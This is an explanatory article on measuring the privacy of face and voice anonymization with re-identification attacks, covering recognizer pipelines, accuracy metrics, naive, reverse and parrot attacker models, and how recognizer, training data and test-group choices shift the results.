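# How re-identification attacks measure the privacy of face anonymization

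## How face recognition works and what anonymization tries to prevent

Face anonymization is any change to a face image meant to stop people or software from identifying the person in it. Some papers call it de-identification or obfuscation. A familiar example is blurring passers-by in street photography, but hospitals also need it when they share video of patients with researchers, as do laboratories when they publish collections of facial expressions. In those two cases, a black rectangle over each face would protect the people but make the images useless for their purpose. In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of 112 methods, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) define the task as preventing both automated systems and human observers from recognizing the person while keeping whatever the intended use requires, such as expression or medical signs.

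The survey dates the first successful demonstration of face recognition by machine to 1991 and the first dedicated anonymization technique to 1996. To test a technique, researchers usually stage a re-identification attack. They anonymize photos of people whose identities they know, run face recognition on the results, and count how often it finds the right person. The meaning of that count depends on how the software processes a photo.

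### From photo to decision

A recognizer compares faces and outputs which of them, if any, show the same person. The usual sequence is detection, alignment, feature extraction and comparison, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial recognizers.

A face recognition system first runs a detector, which finds each face in a photo and marks a few landmarks on it. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the photo so that the landmarks land in standard positions, and crops away the rest. *FDeID-Toolbox* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), which re-implements 17 anonymization methods in one code base to compare them, uses a detector called RetinaFace with five landmarks per face. If the detector misses a face, the later steps have no input, so an anonymization method can defeat a recognizer before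 the software tries to identify anyone.

Next, a neural network turns the cropped face into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. No single number measures a feature such as nose width or the distance between the eyes. The network learns to produce embeddings from photos of many people. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photos together and pushes those of different people apart. FaceNet, an early network of this kind, learned from sets of three photos, two of one person and one of somebody else. Its training penalized any set in which the matching pair was not closer together than a mismatched pair by some margin. ArcFace, the recognizer that anonymization papers use most, applies its margin to the angle between embeddings. AdaFace varies the margin with image quality.

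This training teaches the network to ignore differences between photos of the same person, such as lighting, pose and haircut. This makes anonymization hard to judge by eye, because an edit can look drastic yet barely change the embedding, or be invisible and change it a lot.

To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, most research recognizers compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

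cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Real photos of one person score well below 1. *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models* (Labarbarie, Itier and Puech, 2025) presents a method that replaces a face in a way that the holder of a secret key can undo. Measured with ArcFace, original faces had an average similarity of 0.03 to their anonymized versions and 0.69 to the versions restored with the key.

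The last step compares the similarity score with a threshold, which the system's owner sets as a matter of policy. Grother, Ngan and Watson stress in *NIST Symposium* that similarity scores are not probabilities and that no standard governs their range; some products use 0 to 1, others 0 to 100. A score of 0.6 from one recognizer therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 0.6 from another.

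### Verification and identification

Face recognition software does two jobs, verification and identification. Verification means checking whether two photos show the same person, as when a passport gate compares a traveler with the picture on the passport's chip. Identification means finding which of many known people a photo shows. The labeled photos of known people form the gallery, and the photo the attacker wants to identify is the probe. The software compares the probe with every gallery entry and sorts the entries by similarity.

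Identification is closer to what most people fear when they ask for anonymity, which is that a stranger has one picture of them and a large collection of named pictures from elsewhere. Grother gives a LinkedIn portrait and a wedding picture as examples of gallery photos, and lists the public website PimEyes among working face search services.

Identification can be closed-set or open-set. In closed-set identification, the attacker knows that the person is somewhere in the gallery, so the recognizer can always return the best match. In open-set identification, the person may be absent, so the recognizer returns no one if no score is above a threshold. Grother similarly distinguishes investigations, where a human reviews the top candidates however low their scores, from "lights out" systems, which act without review and only on scores above a threshold.

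In a toy example, each embedding has two numbers instead of hundreds, and the gallery holds Ana, Ben and Carla. The probe is a new photo of Ana, with embedding (0.8, 0.6). All the embeddings have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

| Gallery person | Embedding | Similarity to probe | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
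| Ana | (1, 0) | 0.80 | match | match |
| Ben | (0, 1) | 0.60 | match | no match |
| Carla | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | no match | no match |

Closed-set identification correctly returns Ana without using a threshold. Open-set identification also returns only Ana at a threshold of 0.7, but at 0.5 it returns Ben too, which is a false accept. If Ana is removed from the gallery, Ben becomes the best match. Closed-set identification and open-set identification at 0.5 then both wrongly return Ben, while open-set identification at 0.7 correctly returns nobody.

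Suppose Ana is back in the gallery and someone anonymizes the probe, moving its embedding to (0.6, 0.8). Ana's similarity drops to 0.60 and Ben's rises to 0.80. The recognizer now returns Ben as the top match, so by the simplest measure the anonymization worked. But Ana is still second on the list, where a human reviewer would look, and Ben has been wrongly identified. The survey by Wei and colleagues counts this false match as a failure too, since in their formulation an anonymized face should match no real person.

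### The metrics

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of probes for which the best match in the gallery is the right person. Top-k accuracy is the share for which the right person is among the k best matches. In the example, the anonymized probe fails at rank 1 and succeeds at top 2. Both measures need to be compared with the accuracy of random guessing, which at rank 1 is 1/N for a gallery of N people. A rank-1 accuracy of 5% would be far below chance in a gallery of three people, but in a gallery of 1,000 it is fifty times chance and a serious leak.

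For verification, the false accept rate (FAR) is the share of different-person pairs that the recognizer wrongly accepts as the same person at a given threshold. The true accept rate (TAR) is the share of same-person pairs that it correctly accepts at that threshold. (NIST instead reports the false non-match rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that fall below the threshold.) With Ana's clear photo, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the FAR from zero to one pair in two and leaves the TAR at 100%. Since anyone can reach a TAR of 100% by accepting every pair, researchers fix the FAR first. "TAR at 0.1% FAR" is the share of same-person pairs accepted when the threshold lets through at most one different-person pair in a thousand. Some papers report plain verification accuracy, the share of all pairs judged correctly. If half the pairs are same-person pairs, random guessing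 scores 50% on that measure, so a result of 55% is close to complete failure for the attacker.

An FAR of 0.1% is strict for a single comparison, but searching a gallery of 12 million people at that threshold would return about 12,000 strangers for each probe. An FAR of one in a million would still return about twelve. Large searches therefore need far stricter thresholds than most anonymization papers use, and a figure like "99% accurate" means little without the task, the gallery size and the FAR.

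### How well it works on clear photos

An anonymization score needs a baseline, which is the same recognizer's performance on the untouched photos. In academic tests, this is usually close to perfect. In their toolbox paper, Wei and colleagues tested ArcFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of 13,233 web photos of 5,749 people, and measured a verification accuracy of 99.25% and a TAR of 98.37% at 0.1% FAR. On AgeDB, another set of uncontrolled photos, the TAR was 95.82%. The choice of recognizer can matter more than the choice of photos. On clear LFW pairs, again at 0.1% FAR, Labarbarie and colleagues measured a TAR of 99.62% for AdaFace, 99.06% for ArcFace and only 90.96% for FaceNet. An evaluator who used FaceNet and ignored the baseline would wrongly attribute about nine percentage points of recognition failure to the anonymization.

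NIST's tests are much larger. In 2019 NIST found that the best algorithms, given good portraits and a gallery of 12 million people, ranked the right person first in all but about 0.1% of searches. Algorithms have since become better at matching harder photos. In the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), who develops recognizers, put rank-1 accuracy at about 95% for several algorithms that matched frontal to profile views in a gallery of 1.6 million. Grother placed his own 2004 portrait among 12 million others and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked it first, with high scores, when given pictures of him taken in shadow and in full profile.

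An attacker doesn't need the market leader's product either. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the product ranked 112th out of more than 350 on border photos in March 2026 missed only 1.08% of true pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between vendors in NIST's search test were still narrowing in August.

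These figures mostly describe cooperative subjects or decent cameras. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that accuracy is much lower on surveillance images of people who are not posing. In Grother's summary, a face search succeeds every time, with exceptions such as twins, if it uses a recent leading algorithm, the gallery contains a matching photo that is not too old, the searched image is of reasonable quality, and nobody has manipulated it. Anonymization is meant to break the last two conditions.

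### The main ways to break the match

Blurring averages each pixel with its surroundings, and pixelation replaces each block of pixels with a single color, so both discard fine detail. The k-Same method replaces a face with the average of k similar faces. Because the same average is used for all k people, recognition should in theory succeed at most 1/k of the time.

Differentially private filters add enough random noise to formally guarantee that any two inputs the designer defines as neighbors give nearly the same distribution of outputs. A cloak is a small, nearly invisible change to a photo, computed to mislead a recognizer while leaving the person recognizable to friends. Generative methods replace the face with a new, realistic one, usually keeping the pose and background.

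### Why success and failure are not equally informative

A single successful re-identification attack is enough to show that an anonymization method fails on the photos tested. Wei and colleagues applied a mild Gaussian blur to LFW faces and ran ArcFace on them. The true accept rate at a 0.1% false accept rate was 98.33%, against 98.37% for the clear photos. ArcFace could not have matched the blurred faces unless identifying information had survived the blur. Because ArcFace is an ordinary, publicly available recognizer, anyone else could extract that information too.

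A low score does not prove that the identity is gone, because the identity may remain in a form that this particular recognizer cannot read. G²Face, a generative method, for example, paints a new face and hides data about the original inside the picture so that the original can be restored later. Labarbarie and colleagues ran three recognizers on LFW faces anonymized this way and found a TAR between 0.1% and 1.1% at 0.1% FAR, which looks like excellent privacy. After they applied the method's own reversal step, which requires no secret key, the TAR rose to 25% with FaceNet, 76% with ArcFace and 80% with AdaFace. The first test missed the hidden identity because it simulated an attacker who did not try to recover it.

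Even the low score is uncertain. The toolbox paper reports a TAR of 87% on LFW with ArcFace, without any reversal. That result comes from the paper's own re-implementation of G²Face, whereas Labarbarie and colleagues used the publicly released code and weights. Whatever explains the gap, reading only one of the two papers would make the answer seem more settled than it is.

A low similarity score also doesn't rule out a match by a later algorithm. Grother shows two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but algorithms from 2024 and 2025 match them strongly, with a false match rate below one in two million. Those photos were not anonymized, but the same can happen to an anonymized photo, because it stays online while recognizers improve and its publisher cannot go back and blur it more.

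The claim that a method protects identity covers every present and future attacker, but a re-identification test tries only one or a few. Testing stronger attackers, especially ones who know which anonymization method was used, makes a low score more convincing but doesn't prove the claim. The k-Same method and differentially private filters try to avoid this limit with mathematical arguments that cover all attackers at once. The weak point of these arguments is their assumptions, such as what counts as a neighboring input or whether the k averaged faces belong to k different people.

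## What the attacker knows: naive, reverse and parrot tests

Anyone who stages a re-identification attack must decide how much the simulated attacker knows about the anonymization. Newton, Sweeney and Malin showed in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images* (2003; journal version 2005) that this decision alone can change a score from 1% to 100%. They wanted owners of surveillance cameras to be able to share video without letting the recipients track everyone in it. Before proposing their own method, k-Same, they tested whether improvised alterations, such as the pixelation television programs used on interviewees' faces, stop a recognizer.

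### The three tests

In the naive test, the attacker has an ordinary face recognizer and a gallery of named, unaltered pictures, such as driver's license photos. The probes are altered faces, which the attacker runs through the recognizer as if they were unaltered.

In the reverse test, the altered photos form the gallery and the clear photos are the probes. This attacker has the originals and wants to match each one to its altered version. For example, if a company released altered staff portraits alongside each person's answers to a health survey, a colleague with copies of the original portraits could search the released set for each one. Swapping the gallery and the probes can change the result because some recognizers learn their measure of similarity from the gallery.

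In the parrot test, the attacker works out how the publisher changed the faces, makes the same change to the named photos, retrains the recognizer on the results, and then searches. This often takes little extra effort, since anyone with an image editor can draw a black bar over a pair of eyes.

### Masks, pixelation and noise

The photos came from FERET, a US Army database of volunteers' faces photographed between 1993 and 1996. Newton and colleagues aligned and cropped each face to 99 by 134 pixels, or 13,266 gray values. Most of their experiments used 200 randomly chosen people, so a random guess would be right 0.5% of the time.

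Their recognizer was Eigenfaces, the standard baseline at the time. It treats a face as a list of gray values, subtracts the average face of its training set, and finds the patterns of light and dark along which the training faces differ most. It then describes each face by how strongly each pattern appears in it, and returns the gallery face with the closest description. These were the rank-1 accuracies:

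| Alteration | Naive | Parrot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Bar over the eyes | 2% | 100% |
| T-shaped mask over eyes and nose | 1% | 100% |
| Pixelation | 99% | 100% |
| Whole face blacked out | 0% | 0% |

In the naive test, both masks looked almost as safe as blacking out the whole face, but they gave no protection against the parrot attack. Pixelation failed even the naive test, although the blocks were 15 to 30 pixels across on a face 99 pixels wide. This is probably because Eigenfaces depends mostly on broad patterns of light and dark, which remain after the pixels in each block are averaged.

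The reverse attack did about as well as the naive one on most alterations, but much better on random noise. Newton and colleagues put random gray values at the same set of pixel positions in every face. With 6,000 pixels changed, naive accuracy was 23%. With 9,000 changed, which is 68% of the face, it fell to 1%, but the reverse attack still matched 70% of the faces. They had suspected that altered photos might work better as the gallery, because the effect of the alteration could then spread thinly over many of the recognizer's patterns. An evaluator who ran only the naive test would have reported near-perfect privacy, even though someone with the original photos could match most of the faces.

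They also turned every pixel black or white, depending on whether its gray value was below or above a threshold. Naive accuracy peaked at 30%, with the threshold at 118 on a scale from 0 to 255. Parrot accuracy stayed above 10%, twenty times chance, for every threshold from 5 to 250, even though almost the whole face is a single color at either end of that range.

### Why copying the alteration works

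In a toy example, each face has only two gray values, one for the eyes and one for the mouth, and the recognizer returns the nearest gallery face. A bar mask sets the eye value to 0, so Ana's face changes from (200, 100) to (0, 100). The table compares masked Ana with a clear gallery and then with a masked one.

| Gallery person | Clear face | Distance from masked Ana | Masked face | Distance from masked Ana |
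|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (200, 100) | 200 | (0, 100) | 0 |
| Ben | (120, 110) | 120 | (0, 110) | 10 |
| Carla | (50, 130) | 58 | (0, 130) | 30 |

All three masked faces are closest to Carla's in the clear gallery, because her eyes are darkest and so most like a black bar. The naive attack therefore returns Carla for everyone and is right one time in three, the same as chance. The mask shifts every probe away from the gallery in the same direction, by more than the differences between people. Once the attacker masks the gallery too, the eye values are all 0 and cancel out, so the match depends on the mouths, which the mask doesn't change.

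Retraining does this for a real recognizer. When Eigenfaces trains on masked faces, the average face also has a bar, so subtracting that average removes the bar from every photo. The recognizer then finds patterns in how faces differ outside the mask. A neural network can adapt similarly by learning to rely on whatever parts of the face the alteration leaves.

A retrained recognizer can only use differences that remain in the pictures. Blacked-out faces are all identical, so even a recognizer trained on thousands of them could do no better than guess.

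### The same photo on both sides

In every test, the gallery picture and the probe came from the same original photo, which pushed all these numbers up. FERET also has a second frontal picture of most people, taken within five minutes of the first in the same lighting but with a different expression. When Eigenfaces had to match one of these pictures to the other, without any anonymization, it found the right person only a little over 70% of the time. Newton and colleagues avoided the second picture on purpose. Recognizers of the time did poorly when time had passed between photos, and the researchers didn't want to attribute those failures to the mask.

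That reasoning is sound for the naive test. The attacker had the unmasked version of the same photo and still failed 98% of the time, so the mask caused the entire drop from 100% success.

A parrot test with only one photo per person can fail to show that a mask removes useful information. Drawing a bar over two copies of the same photo gives two identical pictures, which any recognizer can match. In the toy example, suppose Ana has a second photo at (195, 106). Unmasked, it is still closest to her gallery photo, at a distance of 8 against 75 for Ben's. Masked, it becomes (0, 106), which is 6 from Ana's masked gallery photo and 4 from Ben's, so the parrot attack picks the wrong person.

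As an extreme example, suppose a program converts each photo into a pattern of dots. The same photo always produces the same pattern, but changing a single pixel produces a completely unrelated one. The program would score 100% on this parrot test, although nobody could use its output to link two different photos of a person. The 100% in the table therefore shows that the altered photo remained distinguishable from the other 199, but not what share of people an attacker could identify from a different picture.

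The main finding still holds, because later work repeated the comparison with different photos. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) used at least eight photos per person and kept the training and test photos separate. The parrot attack beat the naive one on the eye mask and on all but two of the other face anonymization methods tested. A method that passes the same-photo test also deserves some credit, since the attacker could hardly have an easier task. Newton and colleagues' k-Same passed, staying below its limit of 1/k in all three tests. Real attackers also sometimes have the same photo, for example when a newspaper blurs a portrait that is also on the person's social media profile.

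### Grading attackers by what they know

Researchers who anonymize voices ran into the same problem some years later. Speaker anonymization changes a recording so that the voice no longer reveals who is talking, and its evaluators try to re-identify the speaker with software that compares voices. Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers*, objected that all earlier studies had assumed an attacker who didn't know about the alteration. They proposed three grades of attacker:

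- An ignorant attacker doesn't know that anyone has altered the recording.
- A semi-informed attacker knows the algorithm and how it picks its settings, but not the settings it picked.
- An informed attacker knows those settings too.

The distinction matters when a method makes choices the attacker cannot see. Srivastava and colleagues tested voice conversion, which makes a speaker sound like another person, the target. They compared using one target for everyone, one for each speaker, and a new random one for each recording. Unlike Newton and colleagues, they gave the attacker other recordings of the speakers than those under attack.

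They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the software wrongly accepts different-speaker pairs as often as it wrongly rejects same-speaker pairs. An attacker who guesses gets 50%, and the best software got 4.3% on the original voices. With one of the converters, a neural network, the rates were as follows:

| Target voice | Ignorant | Semi-informed | Informed |
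|---|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 27.7% | 13.6% | 4.7% |
| One per speaker | 32.2% | 43.0% | 0.2% |
| New for each recording | 30.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |

All three strategies look about equally good against the ignorant attacker, but their results differ in the other columns. Drawing a new target for each recording gave almost no protection, because an attacker who retrained on randomly converted speech did nearly as well as on the original voices.

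Giving each speaker a personal target protected best against the semi-informed attacker, who did even worse than the ignorant one. That attacker had to guess the targets, and converting a suspect's voice to the wrong target made the match harder. But the informed attacker did better on these recordings than on unaltered speech, probably because a personal target identifies the speaker to anyone who knows who got which. This strategy therefore protects speakers only if the assignment stays secret.

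Retraining was an important part of the attack. Srivastava and colleagues also tested attackers who converted the suspects' recordings but kept software trained on unaltered speech, and those attackers had much higher error rates. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) describes a similar attacker, called lazy-informed, who knows the system but doesn't retrain. Whether the attacker retrains also matters in face papers, where "parrot" can mean anything from altering the gallery to training a whole network on altered faces.

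The semi-informed attacker has since become the standard in this field. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a recurring competition, used ignorant, lazy-informed and semi-informed attackers in 2020, but only semi-informed ones in 2022 and 2024 (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, 2026). The organizers strengthened the attacker further for the 2026 edition by training its software on about 9,000 hours of converted speech before adapting it to the system under test (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*).

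Some researchers treat the score against this attacker as a lower bound on the protection that a system provides. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) describes it this way, with some exceptions. The bound holds only if nobody finds a stronger attack.

Papers also use these labels differently. In *V-Cloak* (2022), the semi-informed attacker knows that a recording is anonymized but not with which tool, and compares it with clear recordings. This amounts to Newton and colleagues' naive attack. Hanisch and colleagues treat the parrot test as another name for the informed attacker, while Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022), in *Fantômas*, count both semi-informed and informed attackers as parrots. The difference between those two attackers matters for random noise, because an attacker may know how much noise a publisher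 adds without knowing which values went into a particular photo. It is trivial for a fixed bar over the eyes, which involves no hidden choice.

### The enemy knows the system

The argument for testing against well-informed attackers comes from cryptography. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Tekli, Al Bouna and colleagues cite Claude Shannon's version, "the enemy knows the system," in *A Framework for Evaluating Image Obfuscation under Deep Learning-Assisted Privacy Attacks*. Srivastava and colleagues call the opposite approach "security by obscurity," a dismissive term from the security profession.

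*SEBA* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2024), a software framework for testing anonymized faces and other biometric data, applies the principle to anonymization. In its attacker model, the attacker knows the anonymization method and its parameters, but none of the secrets used in the process. Bars, blurs and pixelation use no secrets, so under this model the attacker knows everything about them.

This assumption is realistic because the method is hard to hide. Anyone can see that a face is blurred or has a bar across it. Srivastava and colleagues point out that an attacker can read the code of an open-source tool or of an app on the user's own device. *Fantômas* suggests that if a social media site anonymizes uploads, the attacker can upload ordinary photos and collect matching pairs of clear and altered ones, without needing to know how the method works. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy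 Enhancement* (2021) likewise describes an attack that needs only a small database and the ability to run the protection method as a black box.

Not knowing the exact settings may not hinder an attacker much either. Tekli and colleagues simulated attackers who knew that the faces were blurred but not how strongly. An attacker who trained on one well-chosen blur strength could attack faces blurred at a range of other strengths. The strongest attacker, who knew the settings and which people were in the dataset, re-identified 692 of 854 people from blurred faces.

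Hanisch and colleagues illustrate the principle with a thought experiment in which an anonymizer cuts each face photo into square blocks and shuffles them the same way every time. A photo 224 pixels on a side has 49 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which can be arranged in about 6 × 10⁶² ways. A recognizer trained on ordinary faces would most likely fail on the shuffled photos, so the naive test would indicate excellent privacy. But the shuffle keeps every pixel, so anyone who learns it can recover the original photo.

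The parrot attacker doesn't even need to reverse it. The distance between two faces *a* and *b* with *N* pixels each is

d(*a*, *b*) = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*_N − *b*_N)²]

Shuffling both faces in the same way only reorders the terms in the sum, so the distance between them stays the same. Eigenfaces retrained on shuffled faces would therefore make the same matches as on clear ones, whether the two images are different photos of a person or copies of one photo. In that respect the shuffle is weaker than the bar mask, which destroys the eyes, and far weaker than the imaginary dot pattern.

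Todt and colleagues ran this experiment in *Fantômas*. Their attack learned the shuffle by comparing the colors of clear and scrambled example photos, then undid it on pictures of 300 other people. Face recognition worked as well on the restored pictures as on photos that had never been scrambled.

### Attackers with ordinary tools

One counterargument is that few people who want to identify a stranger will retrain a neural network. They will upload the picture to a face search website and look at the results. For similar reasons, some evaluators still assume a limited attacker. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) studies one who has no access to the anonymization system and so can't imitate it, and *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) tests an ignorant attacker alongside a semi-informed one. *Speaker anonymisation using the McAdams coefficient*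 (2020) leaves out the fully informed attacker as unlikely, and Srivastava and colleagues take a similar view of their fully informed attacker, except when all speakers share one target voice.

The reply is somewhat convincing for faces, because the user of a search site can submit a masked face but can't draw masks on the millions of photos in the site's index. A parrot attack needs a gallery that the attacker controls, which usually means a list of suspects and some photos of each. The naive test, run with a good current recognizer, gives a fair estimate of what a curious stranger could do today.

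But it is often a poor guide to whether a photo is safe to publish. A company that runs a search site can alter its index and retrain its recognizer once to give every customer the stronger attack, even against photos already online. Todt and colleagues add in *SEBA* that anonymization ought to protect everybody, including people who are easier than most to identify. A witness or a dissident may also have an enemy who is more persistent than the average stranger.

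Many papers don't seem to have weighed these considerations. Hanisch and colleagues found that most evaluations of anonymization simply reused the recognizers, datasets and scenarios from evaluations of face recognition. A recognizer trained on clear photos is the natural choice for evaluating face recognition, but using one in a privacy test assumes that the attacker doesn't know the photo is anonymized. This assumption usually goes unstated.

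The right test depends on what the publisher needs to know. The naive test measures whether existing tools will identify the person. The reverse test measures whether someone who has the original pictures can match them to the released ones, which matters most when the released pictures come with sensitive records. The parrot test measures whether the altered faces still differ enough to tell people apart, if it uses different photos of each person.

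A high naive score, like the 99% for pixelation, is enough to reject a method. If the score is low, the evaluator still has to try the parrot attack. The parrot attack can't replace the naive one, because knowing more doesn't always help the attacker. Hanisch and colleagues found that a naive recognizer did best against CIAGAN, a method that generates replacement faces. Similarly, the ignorant attacker beat the semi-informed one when each speaker had a personal target voice. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and judge the method by whichever identifies more people.

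## How the choice of recognizer, test subjects and metric changes the score

An evaluator running a parrot attack still has to pick a recognizer, decide how thoroughly to adapt it, choose whose photos to test, and decide how to turn the matches into a score. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch and colleagues tried several attacks on the same anonymized faces and tested groups of different sizes. Changing only the recognizer raised accuracy on blurred faces from below 30% to above 60%.

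### Retraining the network

Hanisch and colleagues drew 1,000 people at random from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photos, with 8 to 20 pictures of each, and set aside 9,000 other people for training. They cropped the photos to the face, rotated them until the eyes were level, and applied ten anonymization methods. These were a bar over the eyes, Gaussian blur, k-Same-Pixel, the cloaking tool Fawkes, the face generators DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN, three filters derived from differential privacy (DP Pix, DP Samp and DP Snow), and k-RTIO, which lays a scrambled, semi-transparent image over the face. They chose settings at which recognition was poor to begin with, which left room for a better attack to improve it. Their results can therefore be used to compare attacks, but not to tell which of the ten methods is best.

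Hanisch and colleagues tried six standard recognizers: the neural networks ArcFace, FaceNet and VGG-Face, a fourth network combined with nearest-neighbor matching, Eigenfaces, and a program that compares only the positions of 478 points on the face. The attacker enrolled three quarters of each person's anonymized photos, storing them in the recognizer under that person's name, and then tried to identify the rest. The neural networks had learned to produce embeddings from clear faces only. The researchers also trained a seventh recognizer, an ArcFace network, on anonymized photos of the other 9,000 people before enrolling anyone.

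A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. The rank-1 accuracies fell into these ranges:

| Method | Standard recognizers | Retrained ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 30–60%, except with Eigenfaces | above 60% |
| Blur, DP Snow | below 30% | above 60% |
| Eye bar, k-RTIO, DP Pix, DeepPrivacy | below 30% | 30–60% |
| k-Same-Pixel, CIAGAN, DP Samp | below 30% | below 30% |

Enrolling anonymized photos was not enough for the standard networks. A network trained only on sharp faces relies partly on fine detail. Blur removes that detail, so the network probably gives many people similar embeddings. Enrolling blurred photos brings the gallery embeddings closer to the probe embeddings, but doesn't make different people's embeddings easier to tell apart. Retraining changes how the network computes embeddings, so that it can use any remaining differences between blurred faces that correlate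 with identity.

Retraining made little difference for k-Same-Pixel and weakened the attack on CIAGAN. CIAGAN replaces each face with another that shares traits such as age and sex, and Hanisch and colleagues suspect that this makes the training data less useful. If CIAGAN turns three photos of Ana into three different strangers, a network trained to match them learns little that would help it recognize her in a fourth. k-Same-Pixel averages ten faces, which may leave little individual detail to learn. Even so, a score just under 30% would be hundreds of times the rate expected by chance.

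A recognizer's performance on clear photos poorly predicted its performance on anonymized ones. Eigenfaces was the worst recognizer on clear photos, yet it beat most of the others on photos anonymized with blur or DP Pix. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports a similar reversal among cloaks computed to mislead ArcFace. OPOM-Convex Hull protected more photos than AdvFaces+ against ArcFace (68.5% to 58.4%), but fewer against another network, MobileNet (56.4% to 62.3%).

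Two tests may differ greatly in the strength of their attackers even if both use ArcFace. In the FDeID-Toolbox tests, ArcFace accepted 98% of clear same-person pairs from LFW at a false accept rate of 0.1%. In *FairDeFace*, a comparison of seven anonymization methods, Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) measured only 84%, at a far more lenient false accept rate of 10%. They attribute the lower score partly to their harder photos and partly to the version of ArcFace in DeepFace, a free software library.

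### How much of the training data to anonymize

Hanisch and colleagues also trained ArcFace on mixtures in which only 25%, 50% or 75% of the photos were anonymized. For most methods, these mixtures worked about as well as fully anonymized data, so an attacker may need only a modest number of anonymized photos. For DP Snow, which turns random pixels gray, the 75% mixture worked better than fully anonymized data.

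The effect was stronger in a parallel experiment on the walking patterns of 57 people. At two levels of random noise, the recognizer was no more accurate than chance when none of its training data was noisy, did best when 25% was, and got worse with each further step up to 100%.

Hanisch and colleagues' explanation is that the network uses clear photos to learn which features distinguish people, and noisy photos to learn how to find those features when some pixels are missing. The first task is harder if every training photo is noisy. An evaluator who trains only on fully anonymized photos can therefore underestimate the attacker, at least for methods that add random noise.

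### Fewer and more distinct people

Most evaluators of anonymization reuse face recognition tests that are hard for the recognizer, with many people, poor photos and strangers who look alike. Each of these difficulties makes the anonymization score better. In a gallery of 1,000 people, many have a near-double, and a slight blur may be enough to make the recognizer confuse the two. If the gallery held only an old man and two young women, the blur might have to hide differences in age and sex.

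Real attackers often have a short list of people who could be in a photo. A photo from an office party limits the list to the staff and their guests, and Hanisch and colleagues point out that a device identifier or an apparent age can narrow it further. They therefore repeated the attack with the retrained ArcFace on random groups of 500 people, then 250, and so on down to 3, with ten draws at each size. As the groups shrank, accuracy rose for every method. It soon reached the level for clear photos on Fawkes, but approached that level more slowly on blur, the eye bar and k-RTIO. The results also varied more between draws, because a single pair of lookalikes makes a large difference in a group of three.

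They then tried four ways of choosing people who are easy to tell apart:

- Classification keeps the people whom a recognizer identifies most accurately from their anonymized photos.
- Metadata uses recorded traits such as age and sex. It starts with the two people who differ most and keeps adding the person farthest from the average of those already chosen.
- Center follows the same procedure with the embeddings of anonymized photos in place of recorded traits.
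- Distinctive favors people whose own photos have embeddings close together and far from everyone else's.

Averaged over the ten anonymizations, all four selection methods gave the attacker higher accuracy than the best random draw in groups of more than 62 people. In smaller groups, Metadata did worse than the best random draw. Classification and Center raised accuracy the most, by more than 10% over the best random draw in groups of 15 to 500. In groups of three chosen by Classification, the attacker identified every photo anonymized with DP Samp and about 90% of those anonymized with k-Same-Pixel, compared with about 60% for k-Same-Pixel in random groups of three. With 1,000 people, the attacker had identified less than 30% of the photos anonymized with either method.

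Part of this gain could be luck. Suppose a recognizer identifies 30% of all photos, everyone is equally hard to recognize, and each person has five test photos. The chance that it identifies all five photos of a person is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Among 1,000 people, this would happen by chance for two or three, and Classification would select them. Hanisch and colleagues repeated the split between enrolled and test photos ten times, which reduces this problem, but they still used the same photos for selection and testing. Testing on new photos of the selected people would better show how much of the gain is luck.

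Attackers don't get to choose whose photos they attack, but a publisher who releases 1,000 faces releases the easiest ones too.

The choice of photo collection can even reverse the ranking of two anonymization methods. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues compared DP Snow with their own version of k-Same on two collections balanced by race and sex, BFW and DemogPairs. In BFW, ArcFace failed to match 65% of the DP Snow faces to their originals and only 27% of the k-Same faces. In DemogPairs, it failed on 48% of the DP Snow faces and 79% of the k-Same faces. ArcFace's accuracy on clear photos doesn't explain the reversal, since it matched 86% of clear pairs in BFW and 81% in DemogPairs.

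### Lucky guesses and near misses

Accuracy rises in smaller groups partly because guessing gets easier. Chance is 0.1% among 1,000 people and 33.3% among three. To separate the two effects, suppose that the attacker truly recognizes a share *s* of the photos and guesses at random on the rest. With *N* people in the gallery, the accuracy *A* is then

*A* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*

Solving for *s* gives a score corrected for chance:

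*s* = (*A* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)

An accuracy of 10% among 1,000 people gives *s* = (0.100 − 0.001)/0.999, or 9.9%. An accuracy of 40% among three people gives *s* = (0.400 − 0.333)/0.667, or 10%. The second accuracy is four times the first, almost entirely because a random guess is more likely to be right among three people.

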